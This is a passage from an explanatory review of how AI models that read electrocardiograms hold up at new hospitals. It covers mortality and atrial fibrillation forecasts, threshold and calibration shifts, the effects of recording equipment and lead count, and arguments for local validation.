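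The main measure is the C-index, which extends the AUROC to the timing of events. It is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first, counting only pairs where it is clear who did.

The researchers tested AIRE unchanged on Brazilians with heart damage from Chagas disease (SaMi-Trop) and on Brazilian primary care patients (CODE). They then retrained it on 75% of the CODE data to make a second model, AIRE-primary care, which they tested on volunteers from ELSA-Brasil, a study of public employees, and UK Biobank, a long-term British health study. The death rates below are calculated from the paper's counts and average follow-up.

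| Group | Mean age (standard deviation) | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Model | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, internal test | 58 (19) | 54 | AIRE | 0.775 |
| SaMi-Trop | 59 (13) | 31 | AIRE | 0.773 |
| CODE, ten-second ECGs | 52 (18) | 9 | AIRE | 0.762 |
| CODE, internal test | 52 (18) | 9 | AIRE-primary care | 0.802 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 52 (9) | 5 | AIRE-primary care | 0.713 |
| UK Biobank | 64 (8) | 3 | AIRE-primary care | 0.638 |

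(The ages and death rates describe each whole cohort, not only the patients in the test.)

Patients in CODE died at a sixth of the Boston rate, yet AIRE ranked them by risk almost as well as it ranked Boston patients. A large difference in baseline risk therefore doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. The predicted risks could still be far too high, which can't be seen from the C-index because it measures only ranking.

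The result in UK Biobank is much worse, but the model tested there was AIRE-primary care, not the Boston model. Compared fairly, against its own internal result, AIRE-primary care's C-index fell from 0.802 internally to 0.638 in UK Biobank.

Part of that loss probably comes from differences in case mix, especially age. *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms* (2024), a benchmark of more than 500 models, found that models given only age and sex had a median concordance of 0.79 on a public sample of CODE. That is close to what AIRE-primary care achieved from the ECG. An ECG contains signs of age, which are less useful for prediction among volunteers who are nearly all between 50 and 80.

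Some AIRE forecasts performed about as well in UK Biobank as in Boston. A version that predicts future heart failure, which also used age, sex and standard ECG measurements, had a C-index of 0.761 in a group of Boston patients and 0.768 in UK Biobank. *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension* describes another version that predicts future high blood pressure, and MDedge reports a C-index of 0.70 for it in both places.

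The sites also defined death from heart disease or stroke differently. The Boston data included any death within 30 days of a diagnosis code such as heart failure, while UK Biobank used the recorded cause of death. A patient who died of cancer three weeks after a heart failure code would count in the Boston data but not in UK Biobank.

### Was it the threshold?

According to a review by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, AIRE's specificity for five-year mortality was 75.8% in Boston but only 32.8% in UK Biobank. They present this as a warning that thresholds can fail to carry over.

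Neither figure appears in the main text of the AIRE preprint, which reports no specificities. They may come from its supplement or the later journal version, but the review is the only source found for them so far.

The preprint also gives reasons to doubt that the same threshold was used across datasets. Sau and colleagues used different models for Boston and UK Biobank and redefined their risk groups in each dataset. A threshold fixed in Boston should have flagged few UK Biobank volunteers, who died at about a sixteenth of the Boston rate, but 67% of the survivors tested positive. Perhaps the threshold came from Brazil, where patients were 12 years younger on average. A model that relies on signs of age could then give high outputs to healthy older volunteers.

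A threshold can fail even when a model still ranks patients equally well. Suppose the model's outputs for Boston patients who died and for those who survived follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC of 0.831 then fits the reported sensitivity of 75.3% and specificity of 75.8%. If every output rose by one standard deviation, the order of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but specificity at the old threshold would fall to about 38% and sensitivity would rise to about 95%.

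In UK Biobank, sensitivity rose only to 82.0%, because the ranking had worsened too (AUROC 0.654). On the same assumption, the best-balanced threshold would have given a sensitivity and specificity of about 61% each. The poorer ranking therefore accounts for about 15 of the 43 points of lost specificity, and the position of the threshold for the other 28. A new threshold could recover those 28 points, but sensitivity would fall by about 21 points.

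### Counting deaths and dropping survivors

We can also use the review's sensitivities, specificities and predictive values to calculate what share of each test group died within five years. Comparing that share with the death rates in the preprint reveals a problem with follow-up.

| Group | Average follow-up | Five-year deaths expected from the death rate | Share implied by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
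| ELSA-Brasil | 9.4 years | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| CODE | 3.7 years | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| UK Biobank | 3.7 years | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The shares are similar for ELSA-Brasil, where nearly everyone had more than five years of follow-up. For the other two groups, the implied share is about three times too high, probably because someone who dies in the second year counts as a death, but someone last seen alive in the third year has no five-year result and is left out.

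Suppose 5 of every 1,000 people die each year, so that 25 of 1,000 die within five years. If 600 of the 1,000 have only three years of follow-up, researchers see 9 deaths among them and 10 among the other 400. Only the remaining 390 of those 400 are known to have survived five years. Among the 409 people whose five-year outcome is known, 19 died, so the death rate appears to be 4.6% instead of 2.5%.

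This makes positive predictive values look better than they are. The review gives a value of 5.2% for UK Biobank, but with 1.7% of people dying and the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 2%. Two sites with identical patients could report different results because one followed them for longer.

### Atrial fibrillation within a year, or within 90 days

Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Center Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Model*, tested a product made by the company Tempus at three clinical sites. They read patients' charts by hand and included 4,017 people aged 65 or over with no earlier atrial fibrillation and no pacemaker or defibrillator. An event was a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter within a year. Everyone else needed a full year of follow-up, so the researchers left out people who died or moved away during that year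 without a diagnosis.

The model flagged 391 patients, 74 of whom developed the condition (19%). Among the 3,626 it did not flag, 166 did (4.6%). Flagged patients therefore had about four times the risk of the others. Sensitivity was 31% and specificity 92%, above the minimums of 20% and 85% set in advance, but the model missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The abstract gives no AUROC, calibration or results for each site, so it doesn't show whether the risk estimates were accurate at any site.

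In *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation*, Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues (2025) trained their networks on ECGs with a normal rhythm from NYU Langone Health in New York. They counted a patient as a case if another ECG, up to 90 days earlier or later, showed atrial fibrillation. In the abstract they write of predicting "incident" atrial fibrillation, but in the discussion they explain that they aimed to detect a recent episode, not its onset. Some of the ECGs came after the episode, when treatment may already have changed them.

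The study compared ECG models with CHARGE-AF, a score that estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation from age, race, height, weight, blood pressure, smoking, blood pressure drugs and three past diagnoses. One network used the ECG alone, and another also used the score's inputs.

| Test group | Patients | Share with atrial fibrillation | AUROC, ECG alone | AUROC, ECG and CHARGE-AF inputs |
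|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, internal test | 15,343 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Suburban practices, Long Island | 4,215 | 16% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Two hospitals in Greece | 306 | 41% | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The Long Island practices belong to the same health system as the New York hospitals, so the Greek data are the stricter test. In Greece, CHARGE-AF alone had an AUROC of 0.86, and adding an ECG did not improve it. Tarabanis and colleagues attribute the score's unusually good result to the small sample, in which patients with and without atrial fibrillation had very different scores. The predicted outcome also differed, because the Greek ECGs could come from any time before or after an episode.

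Tarabanis and colleagues also argue that the ECG-only network did better in Greece than its AUROC suggests, because its positive predictive value rose from 47% in New York to 54%. But positive predictive value rises with prevalence, which was 20% in New York and 41% in Greece. Flagging patients at random would have matched those prevalences, so the network improved on random flagging by 27 percentage points in New York but only 13 in Greece.

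### Does the AUROC fall by 5–20%?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the AUROC of forecasts falls by 5–20% in outside tests. Their table includes larger falls, but some of those compare different time horizons. For example, the AUROC of a mortality model by Tsai and colleagues is 23% lower for a five-year forecast in Brazil than for a one-year forecast in Taiwan. That comparison is hard to interpret because the horizon's effect on performance depends on the site. In *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms*, the correlation between a model's horizon and its performance was 0.69 in the Brazilian data and −0.80 in the Boston data.

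A fairer test uses only pairs with the same outcome and horizon. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026) provides results beyond the review's figures for ECG-MACE, from Taiwan; SEER, from Stanford; and PreOpNet, which covers patients about to have surgery or another procedure. The last column shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) disappeared.

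| Forecast | Developer's test | Outside test | Fall in AUROC | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER, cardiovascular death, 5 years, one site | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% | 0% |
| AIRE, death, 5 years, CODE | 0.831 | 0.803 | 3% | 8% |
| Tsai and colleagues, death, 1 year | 0.894 | 0.858 | 4% | 9% |
| SEER, another site | 0.83 | 0.78 | 6% | 15% |
| ECG-MACE, death, 1 year | 0.89 | 0.83 | 7% | 15% |
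| Sau and colleagues, atrial fibrillation, 5 years | 0.756 | 0.701 | 7% | 21% |
| Khurshid and colleagues, atrial fibrillation, 5 years | 0.823 | 0.747 | 9% | 24% |
| AIRE, death, 5 years, ELSA-Brasil | 0.831 | 0.731 | 12% | 30% |
| PreOpNet, death, 30 days | 0.83 | 0.707 | 15% | 37% |
| AIRE, death, 5 years, UK Biobank | 0.831 | 0.654 | 21% | 53% |

Six of the ten falls lie between 5% and 20%, so the claim fairly describes the typical loss, but its range is too narrow. It also makes the losses sound small. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a 21% fall removed more than half of AIRE's advantage over guessing. The AIRE result in CODE may not be a true outside test if it came from the model retrained on CODE.

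Lin and colleagues contrast these losses with the results of detection models, which they say have held up in outside tests. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks, because the Mayo Clinic's detection model lost 12% of its AUROC in the Russian population sample, as much as AIRE lost in ELSA-Brasil. Both models went from hospital patients to people whom no doctor had referred. Some of the apparent difference between forecasting and detection may therefore come from who was tested.

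### Correcting the probabilities

When a model ranks patients well but gives them the wrong risks, a hospital can recalibrate it instead of retraining it. The usual formula works on the log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

$$\text{logit}(p')=a+b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

Here *p* is the model's output and *p*′ is the corrected risk. The hospital estimates *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to its own patients' outputs and outcomes.

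Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. To correct a difference between the two, analysts keep *b* at 1 and estimate only the intercept *a*, which is negative if the predictions were too high overall. The calibration slope, which Otabor and colleagues reported for EchoNext-Mini, is the value of *b* when analysts estimate both *a* and *b*. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

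Suppose a model gives a woman a 20% risk of atrial fibrillation. Her log-odds are ln(0.20/0.80), or −1.39. If the hospital changes only the intercept and finds *a* = −0.7, her log-odds become −2.09 and her risk 11.0%. If it estimates both and finds *a* = −0.9 and *b* = 0.8, they become −0.9 + 0.8 × (−1.39), or −2.01, and her risk is 11.8%. The choice matters more for patients with higher or lower risks:

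| Original risk | New intercept only | New intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| 60% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

If the hospital offers monitoring to patients with a risk of at least 15%, the woman qualifies before the correction but not after it. Changing only the threshold, as Attia and colleagues did in Russia, can select the same patients but leaves the stated risks wrong.

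Adjusting a model's intercept corrects an error that shifts everyone's log-odds equally, such as one caused by a lower baseline risk. After this adjustment in *Utility of risk prediction models to detect atrial fibrillation in screened participants*, CHARGE-AF's predictions were accurate for all but the highest-risk tenth of participants, where the score predicted that 1.8% had atrial fibrillation and 1.6% did.

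*Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias* applied CHARGE-AF to 174,644 patients, and the score underestimated their risk. Resetting its baseline, the equivalent of a new intercept for this kind of score, reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 2.8 to 1.9 percentage points. The slope was still only 0.77, which means the predictions remained too spread out, and correcting that requires a new *b* as well.

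Neither correction changes the ranking of patients as long as *b* is positive, so the AUROC stays the same. The corrections also can't fix errors that differ between patients with the same output. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a risk of 20%, but the true risk is 30% for the 100 with diabetes and 10% for the others. The average true risk is 20%, so the formula would change nothing. The model needs retraining, perhaps with diabetes as an input.

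AIRE's C-index in CODE rose from 0.762 to 0.802 after retraining on Brazilian data, although the two tests used different sets of ECGs. Retraining doesn't always help, though. In the original CHARGE-AF study, *Simple Risk Model Predicts Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation*, the score had a C-statistic of only 0.664 in a group from Iceland. A new model fitted to that group with the same variables reached 0.668, so changing the score's weights could not make those variables separate these patients much better.

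### Testing the corrected model

A hospital can't test the correction on the patients it used to estimate *a* and *b*. The fit makes their average corrected risk equal the share who had the outcome. Refitting the formula to their corrected risks would also give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, even if the correction mostly reflected chance.

The danger is greatest when there are few events. With 10 events among many patients, the 95% margin of error for the intercept is about 0.6, which could nearly double or halve every patient's predicted odds. With 240 events, as in the Tempus study, the error in the odds would be about 14%. Estimating a slope as well requires even more data.

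The hospital therefore has to stop adjusting the corrected model and test it on other patients. Sau and colleagues similarly set the boundaries between their risk groups using 5% of each dataset and evaluated those boundaries on the other 95%. Patients from the same years are enough to check whether the correction fitted chance patterns, but the hospital needs later patients to check whether it still holds as treatment changes. For a five-year forecast, those patients must be followed for another five years.

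### How often researchers check calibration

Many studies never reach the point of correcting a model, because they don't measure its calibration. Murray, Temperley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, reviewed ten studies of models that detect heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but fills poorly. The studies covered more than 270,000 people, and four tested their models on outside patients. None reported a formal assessment of calibration. (The review's own results table mentions a Brier score in one study, but only for comparing groups of patients.)

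These were detection models, but reporting is also incomplete for forecasting models. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review of atrial fibrillation models, found calibration slopes or curves in only a minority of studies. One of the models it covers greatly overestimated risk in a low-risk group, and resetting the baseline substantially improved the predictions.

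Tarabanis and colleagues describe their combined model as well calibrated and cite a Brier score of 0.174, but the main text doesn't specify which patients the score covers, so it is hard to interpret. Giving everyone in New York the same 20% risk would have scored 0.16, which is better than 0.174, while a constant forecast in Greece would have scored 0.24, which is worse.

Some researchers report the calibration results a hospital would need. Baj, Gandin and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of discrimination and calibration performance of ECG-based machine learning models*, assessed both calibration and ranking for forecasts of atrial fibrillation. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, an outside test of a model for heart attacks, reports the calibration intercept and slope.

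## How recording equipment changes the signal a model receives

Recalibration can correct a model's outputs at a new hospital without identifying why they were wrong. One possible cause is the recording equipment. The same heartbeat can give a model different input values, depending on where the electrodes sit and how the machine filters and stores the voltage.

### From the skin to the model

The table follows a heartbeat from the electrodes to the model. Its settings are typical of hospital machines and research software.

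| Stage | Typical setting | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode position | Four on the limbs, six on the chest | Height and shape of the waves |
| Amplification | Fixed gain | Height of every wave; cut-off peaks if the gain is too high |
| Sampling | 500 or 1,000 readings a second | Detail in narrow spikes; false slow waves if the rate is too low |
| High-pass filter | Removes what lies below 0.05–1 Hz | The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave |
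| Low-pass filter | Removes what lies above 30–150 Hz | Height of the QRS complex and small notches in it |
| Power-line filter | 50 or 60 Hz | Detail near that frequency |
| Amplitude resolution | About 5 microvolts per step | Small waves, such as the P wave |
| Storage and resampling | Whole numbers in the maker's format; often 250 or 500 readings a second | Scale and timing |

GE HealthCare's *A Guide to ECG Signal Filtering* explains how filters that remove noise can also distort the heart's signal. A high-pass filter removes the slow drift caused by breathing, but it can also spread some of the QRS complex into the ST segment, where doctors look for signs of a heart attack, and so cause a false alarm. A low-pass filter, usually set at 150 Hz, removes muscle noise. Lowering its cut-off removes more noise but shrinks the QRS complex, which matters for diagnoses that depend on the height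 of the complex.

Many models then filter the signal again. *ECG2Gene* (2026), which estimates inherited tumour risk from ECGs, applies a 1 Hz high-pass filter, a 30 Hz low-pass filter and power-line filters for both 50 and 60 Hz. It runs each filter forwards and backwards to limit distortion. For a low-pass filter of its type, the share of a wave of frequency *f* that survives both passes is

$$\frac{1}{1+(f/30)^4}$$

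The second filter, applied after the recording machine's own, passes 94% of the signal at 15 Hz, 50% at 30 Hz and less than 1% at 100 Hz. Whether a hospital's machine cut the signal off at 100 or 150 Hz therefore makes little difference to this model. But the second filter can't restore what the machine has already removed or repair a distorted ST segment.

Scale errors can arise in storage. The machine used by Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, records in steps of 4.88 microvolts, so it stores a one-millivolt spike as about 205. A machine with one-microvolt steps would store the same spike as 1,000. Software that reads both files without converting them would see a QRS complex five times as tall in the second. Some products refuse ECGs with implausible voltages. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models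 for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, 57 of 1,820 ECGs got no answer from the model, 60% of them because the voltage was outside the accepted range. (At Montefiore, the low-pass filter setting was the main reason for rejections.)

Resampling can add false waves to an ECG. If software keeps only 50 readings a second without filtering first, 60 Hz interference from the power supply appears as a 10 Hz wave, well within the frequency range of the heart's electrical signal. An anti-aliasing filter prevents this by removing fast waves before the software lowers the sampling rate.

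### Moving the electrodes

Hamada and colleagues tested how electrode position and noise affect a commercial ECG machine whose software sorts people into four levels of atrial fibrillation risk. They recorded 30 people under 12 conditions. In some, they moved the chest electrodes up or down one rib space or moved the limb electrodes to the torso. In others, they added noise, for example by asking people to grip with their hands. The last recording repeated the first about 15 minutes later, with nothing changed.

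Even in that repeat, four of the 30 people moved by two or three risk levels. The software always gave the same answer when it reanalysed a stored ECG, so the signal must have changed. Seven people moved that far when the chest electrodes were too low, and five did when they were too high. Hamada and colleagues conclude that the position of the chest electrodes influences the result. That is plausible, but the difference between those seven people and the four in the repeat recording could easily be chance.

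### Collections that match on paper

*The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models* (Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2023) uses three public collections: PTB-XL, recorded on Schiller machines; Chapman, recorded on General Electric machines; and Georgia, whose machines are unknown. All three contain ten-second, 12-lead ECGs with 500 readings a second, so in theory they are interchangeable. The voltage scales differed, so the researchers divided each ECG by its own largest value.

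Researchers took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 with a normal rhythm from each of three collections, matched for age and sex. Software then arranged the ECGs on a map by similarity, without using the diagnosis or the source. The two rhythms were partly separate on the map, but so were the three collections.

The team also trained networks on one collection at a time and tested them on all three. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For atrial fibrillation, it was 0.80 on the training collection and 0.76 on the others. For whether a patient was over 50, it fell from 0.70 to 0.65. It fell by 0.04 for first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay between the heart's upper and lower chambers, and by 0.08 for the patient's sex.

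The result for sex is the most informative. Hospitals don't need a cardiologist's judgement to record sex, so differences in labelling are unlikely to explain the loss of performance, whereas they could for atrial fibrillation. The machines are still only one possible cause. Plagwitz and colleagues matched patients by age and sex but could not match them for illnesses or other traits that affect an ECG, so differences between the patients could also contribute.

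In a larger study, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained a network to identify the source of 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank. Its accuracy was 93.4%, slightly below that of the source classifier of Leinonen and colleagues. They also could not attribute the network's success to the machines, the software or any known trait of the patients. The ability to identify the source biased predictions only if the outcome was hard to detect from the ECG, as diabetes is, and more common in some cohorts than in others.

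### Where processing made little difference

In *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Signal Processing in Machine Learning*, Salimi, Kalmady and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the signal processing. They trained three types of model on three public ECG collections, 20 times for each combination, and compared the results for 20 diagnoses.

| What they varied | Settings compared | Diagnoses clearly affected |
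|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 50, 125, 250, 375 and 500 readings a second | 10 of 20 |
| Filter | None, 1–30 Hz, 1–50 Hz and 1–100 Hz | 0 of 20 |
| Normalisation | None, or each signal rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 7 of 20 |

Deep networks detected atrial fibrillation best at higher sampling rates, but across all diagnoses the correlation between sampling rate and performance was only 0.008. Normalisation slightly reduced performance overall. All three models detected high left ventricular voltage and a thickened left ventricle better without it. This is expected because tall waves are a sign of both, and rescaling hides their height.

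Salimi and colleagues trained a new model for each filter setting and tested it on ECGs processed in the same way, so their results don't show whether a locked model would work at a hospital with different filter settings. A network trained only on smoothed signals can learn to work with them, but a locked model can't adjust to a filter it was not trained on. Training on ECGs filtered at 1–100 Hz and testing on the same patients' ECGs filtered at 1–30 Hz would measure how much this mismatch affects performance.

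Some diagnoses are probably robust to changes in the signal. Bender, Gemke and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation*, found that a network still recognised atrial fibrillation in ECGs that experts had marked as noisy in several leads. An irregular heartbeat shows in the timing of the tall spikes, which can be detected despite a good deal of noise, but the same noise may hide a small change in the ST segment.

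### From twelve leads to one

Switching to a handheld recorder, watch or adhesive patch changes the signal much more than switching to a different hospital machine. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested seven published foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large ECG collections. They trained each model for specific tasks on 12-lead hospital ECGs, then ran it on fewer leads without further training.

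On recordings from a handheld device, the models' average AUROC over two heart rhythms ranged from 0.41, worse than guessing, to 0.81. On recordings from a patch, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. These devices differ from hospital machines in their electrodes, hardware and noise as well as their leads, so the researchers also removed leads from ordinary hospital ECGs to isolate the effect of having fewer leads. This test covered 29 benchmarks and 1,673 targets, including diagnoses, measurements and later outcomes. The models' mean AUROCs were between 0.86 and 0.90 with all 12 leads and fell by 0.12 to 0.35 with one or two.

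The second test kept the patients, electrodes and machines the same, so missing leads alone caused those falls. Part of the problem was how the models handled missing leads. Six of the seven require 12 signals, so the researchers had to fill the missing ones with zeros, but networks trained on complete ECGs had no training examples with 11 flat lines. The seventh requires a label for the lead it is given. The patch's lead matches none of the standard 12, and the model's AUROC on the same recordings varied from 0.50 to 0.82 depending on which label the researchers chose.

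Coppola and colleagues built their own model, RELAY, to use only the leads present, without being told which leads they are. Its AUROC was 0.88 on the handheld recordings and 0.82 on the patch recordings, and it fell by 0.08 to 0.13 when they removed leads from hospital ECGs. In a controlled comparison of versions of RELAY, filling in missing leads with zeros lowered the AUROC by about 0.06.

The models' thresholds transferred to the handheld device less well than their rankings did. The researchers set each model's threshold for atrial fibrillation to give 90% specificity on hospital ECGs, then used the same threshold on the handheld device. Four of the seven published models flagged nearly everyone, and the other three each found at most 11% of the cases. RELAY found 98.7% of the cases, but its specificity was 41% rather than 90%.

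Much of these losses seem to come from giving a model an input it was never trained on, rather than from one or two leads containing too little information. In the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge, where teams trained algorithms for two leads, using fewer leads hardly reduced performance. *Time-Dependent ECG-AI Prediction of Fatal Coronary Heart Disease* likewise found no significant difference in AUROC between a model trained on 12 leads and one trained on a single lead. Both comparisons used hospital recordings and limited sets of outcomes.

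### Why another hospital can't isolate the machine

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 at hospital A and 0.84 at hospital B, which uses another make of machine. The missing evidence is how the model would do on A's patients recorded with B's machines. If that AUROC were 0.88, the machines would account for 0.02 of the loss, and the patients, labels and everything else for the remaining 0.04. (This assumes that the effects simply add up. A filter might do more harm in patients whose ECGs are already hard to read.)

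An ordinary test at an independent site doesn't measure the effect of equipment alone, because the patients and the equipment both change. Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, call this a compound shift and give the example of a model built on young adults and then used on elderly people with a different device. Adding hospitals doesn't separate the two effects if each hospital has its own make of machine, which is why Yagi and colleagues could not test their explanation for the Boston and Tokyo results. Results by manufacturer, such as those in the US test of the Mayo-derived product, don't separate them either when the manufacturers' ECGs come from different hospitals.

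*Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* cites several models that were built on data from General Electric's ECG management system and also worked on data from another vendor's system. This is encouraging for hospitals that use the second system, but the signal processing could still have caused a drop in performance that was hidden because the second dataset included patients whose outcomes were easier to predict.

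*Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* rescaled each hospital's data separately to reduce the effect of different machines and filters. Like the rescaling in AnyECG-Echo, this can also remove medical information.

### Designs that can isolate it

The most direct way to study the effect of equipment is to record the same people on two machines. In *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG* (2025), researchers at a Korean hospital trained a model to detect weak hearts from lead I of 151,065 hospital ECGs. They tested it on 2,441 watch recordings, each made within 24 hours of a hospital ECG. As the model's performance on the training data rose during training, its performance on the hospital test ECGs rose with it (a correlation of at least 0.89). The correlation was weaker for the watch recordings, at 0.54 for one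 brand and 0.69 for the other. The abstract doesn't give the final AUROCs, so the size of the loss in performance is unknown.

Paired recordings also need repeats on each machine, as the Tokyo electrode experiment showed. *Validation of a Handheld 6-Lead Device for QT Interval Monitoring* includes them, though it tested a measurement and not an AI model. The QT interval is the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. Over 489 clinic visits, the handheld device's corrected value averaged 3.6 milliseconds longer than the standard machine's, and the differences had a standard deviation of 24.0. Repeat readings had standard deviations of 25.6 on the handheld device and 11.2 on the standard machine. If those errors are independent, they alone would produce a spread of

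$$\sqrt{25.6^2+11.2^2}\approx 28\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The devices' measurements of individual patients differed no more than the devices' own variability would explain. The average bias was small, and the handheld device's main problem was imprecision.

Replaying stored ECGs avoids changes in the heart between recordings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, wanted to use a heart attack model trained on General Electric recordings with a portable machine in Taiwanese ambulances. They passed 194 stored ECGs through a simulator to produce versions in the portable machine's format, then ran the model on both versions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88. Because about half of the ECGs showed a heart attack, this means the model's result changed for roughly 12 of the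 194.

They also report that 94% of the lead signals had a correlation above 0.85 between versions. Correlation doesn't measure differences in scale, so it would be perfect even if the portable machine halved every voltage. A replay also leaves out the portable machine's electrodes, which are a single adhesive piece instead of ten separate ones.

Researchers can test a filter's effect without making new recordings by re-filtering stored ECGs. *A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) put 30 stored lead I recordings through a simulation of a wearable device's 0.5–40 Hz filters. Neither of the two ECG features it uses for diagnosis shifted significantly. With only 30 recordings, this result rules out a large average shift but not a moderate one, and the features could have changed in individual patients even if the average barely moved.

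*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine models at one PTB-XL site, using the numerical summary that a foundation model called ECGFounder makes of each ECG. Comparing machines within one hospital keeps the building and perhaps the doctors the same, but these machines still differed in their years of use, workflow and patients. So even if the machine can be identified from the summary, the hardware isn't necessarily the reason.

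The researchers therefore tested whether a classifier's diagnosis depended on the machine that recorded the ECG. They trained one classifier on data in which machine and diagnosis were correlated, and another on the same data weighted to remove the correlation. Then they reweighted the test ECGs to reverse the correlation. For example, if most ill patients had been recorded on machine A, ill patients recorded on machine B now counted for more. If the first classifier relied on the machine, its performance would drop more than the second's.

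Mussabayeva and colleagues found that a classifier using ECGFounder relied on differences between recording machines, and removing one component of the numerical summary eliminated 91% of the extra loss. They found no such reliance for a pair of machines that had little association with the diagnosis. In a third setup, based on a model called CLEF-Small, the component also carried information about the disease, and removing it would have lowered the AUROC by 0.039.

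### When a hospital replaces its machines

A temporal validation can provide similar evidence if the hospital changes its machines on a known date. Patients seen in the month before and the month after are usually much alike, so a sudden change in the model's outputs on that date points to the equipment rather than to a gradual change in the patients.

The model's outputs are more useful than the AUROC here because they don't require waiting for enough cases. Suppose a hospital records 2,000 ECGs a month and the model normally flags 10% of them. The month-to-month change has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a jump to 14% would stand out. An AUROC calculated from about 14 cases a month, the rate in the Mayo amyloidosis follow-up, would be far too imprecise to show a moderate loss. But the outputs only show that something changed, and finding out whether the model got worse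 still requires echocardiograms or another reference standard.

Replacing the machines ward by ward gives better evidence. If the flagged share rises from 10% to 14% on wards with new machines and from 10% to 11% on wards that kept the old ones, about three percentage points of the rise probably come from the new machines. The comparison fails if the new machines went first to a ward that had just begun to take sicker patients, or if the hospital upgraded its ECG software everywhere on the same day.

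Published examples of this design for ECG models are hard to find, although hospitals replace machines regularly. Researchers who record the machine and filter settings for each ECG in a temporal validation could report the result with little extra work. If the old machines are still available, they could check whether the jump came from the equipment by recording a few hundred patients on both the old and new machines.

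## Whether tests elsewhere can justify use at a new hospital

A hospital that wants to install an ECG model usually supplied none of the data used to build it. Its managers can read about tests at other hospitals, but those hospitals have different patients and often different machines. Collins and colleagues warn that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

### The argument for local tests

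Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, and in a longer preprint called *All models are local* (2023), want each hospital to test on its own patients. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Patients, equipment and care differ between hospitals and change over time, and a model's performance changes with them.
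2. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and a few datasets can't represent every hospital that might buy the model.
3. Good results on those datasets therefore don't establish that the model will work at the next hospital, or keep working anywhere.
4. Even accurate outputs help patients only if local staff act on them well, which tests on stored data don't measure.
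5. Each hospital should therefore test the model before using it and at intervals afterwards, and these tests should replace external validation.

Plenty of evidence shows that performance varies. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths predicted.

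Youssef and colleagues are most worried about models with "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care. If a model for hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how. This worry applies less to a model that uses only ECG voltages, but local settings can still matter a great deal. The Mayo-derived product rejected almost a third of Montefiore's records and under 1% of Boston's, so Montefiore could not have predicted its high rejection rate from the Boston result.

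Tests at other hospitals can be useful even when they are not enough to justify using a model at a new one, so their insufficiency is a weak reason to "replace" them. The phrase "may not even be necessary", which describes these outside tests, appears in the preprint but not in the published letter.

The preprint's main example also supports outside testing. Epic, a US company that makes health record software, reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model on data from three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, and Epic announced that it would adapt the next version to each hospital's patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that external validation produced the poor results when the model was already in wide use. The same kind of test could have exposed the problem before hospitals installed the model.

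### Matching the test to the intended patients

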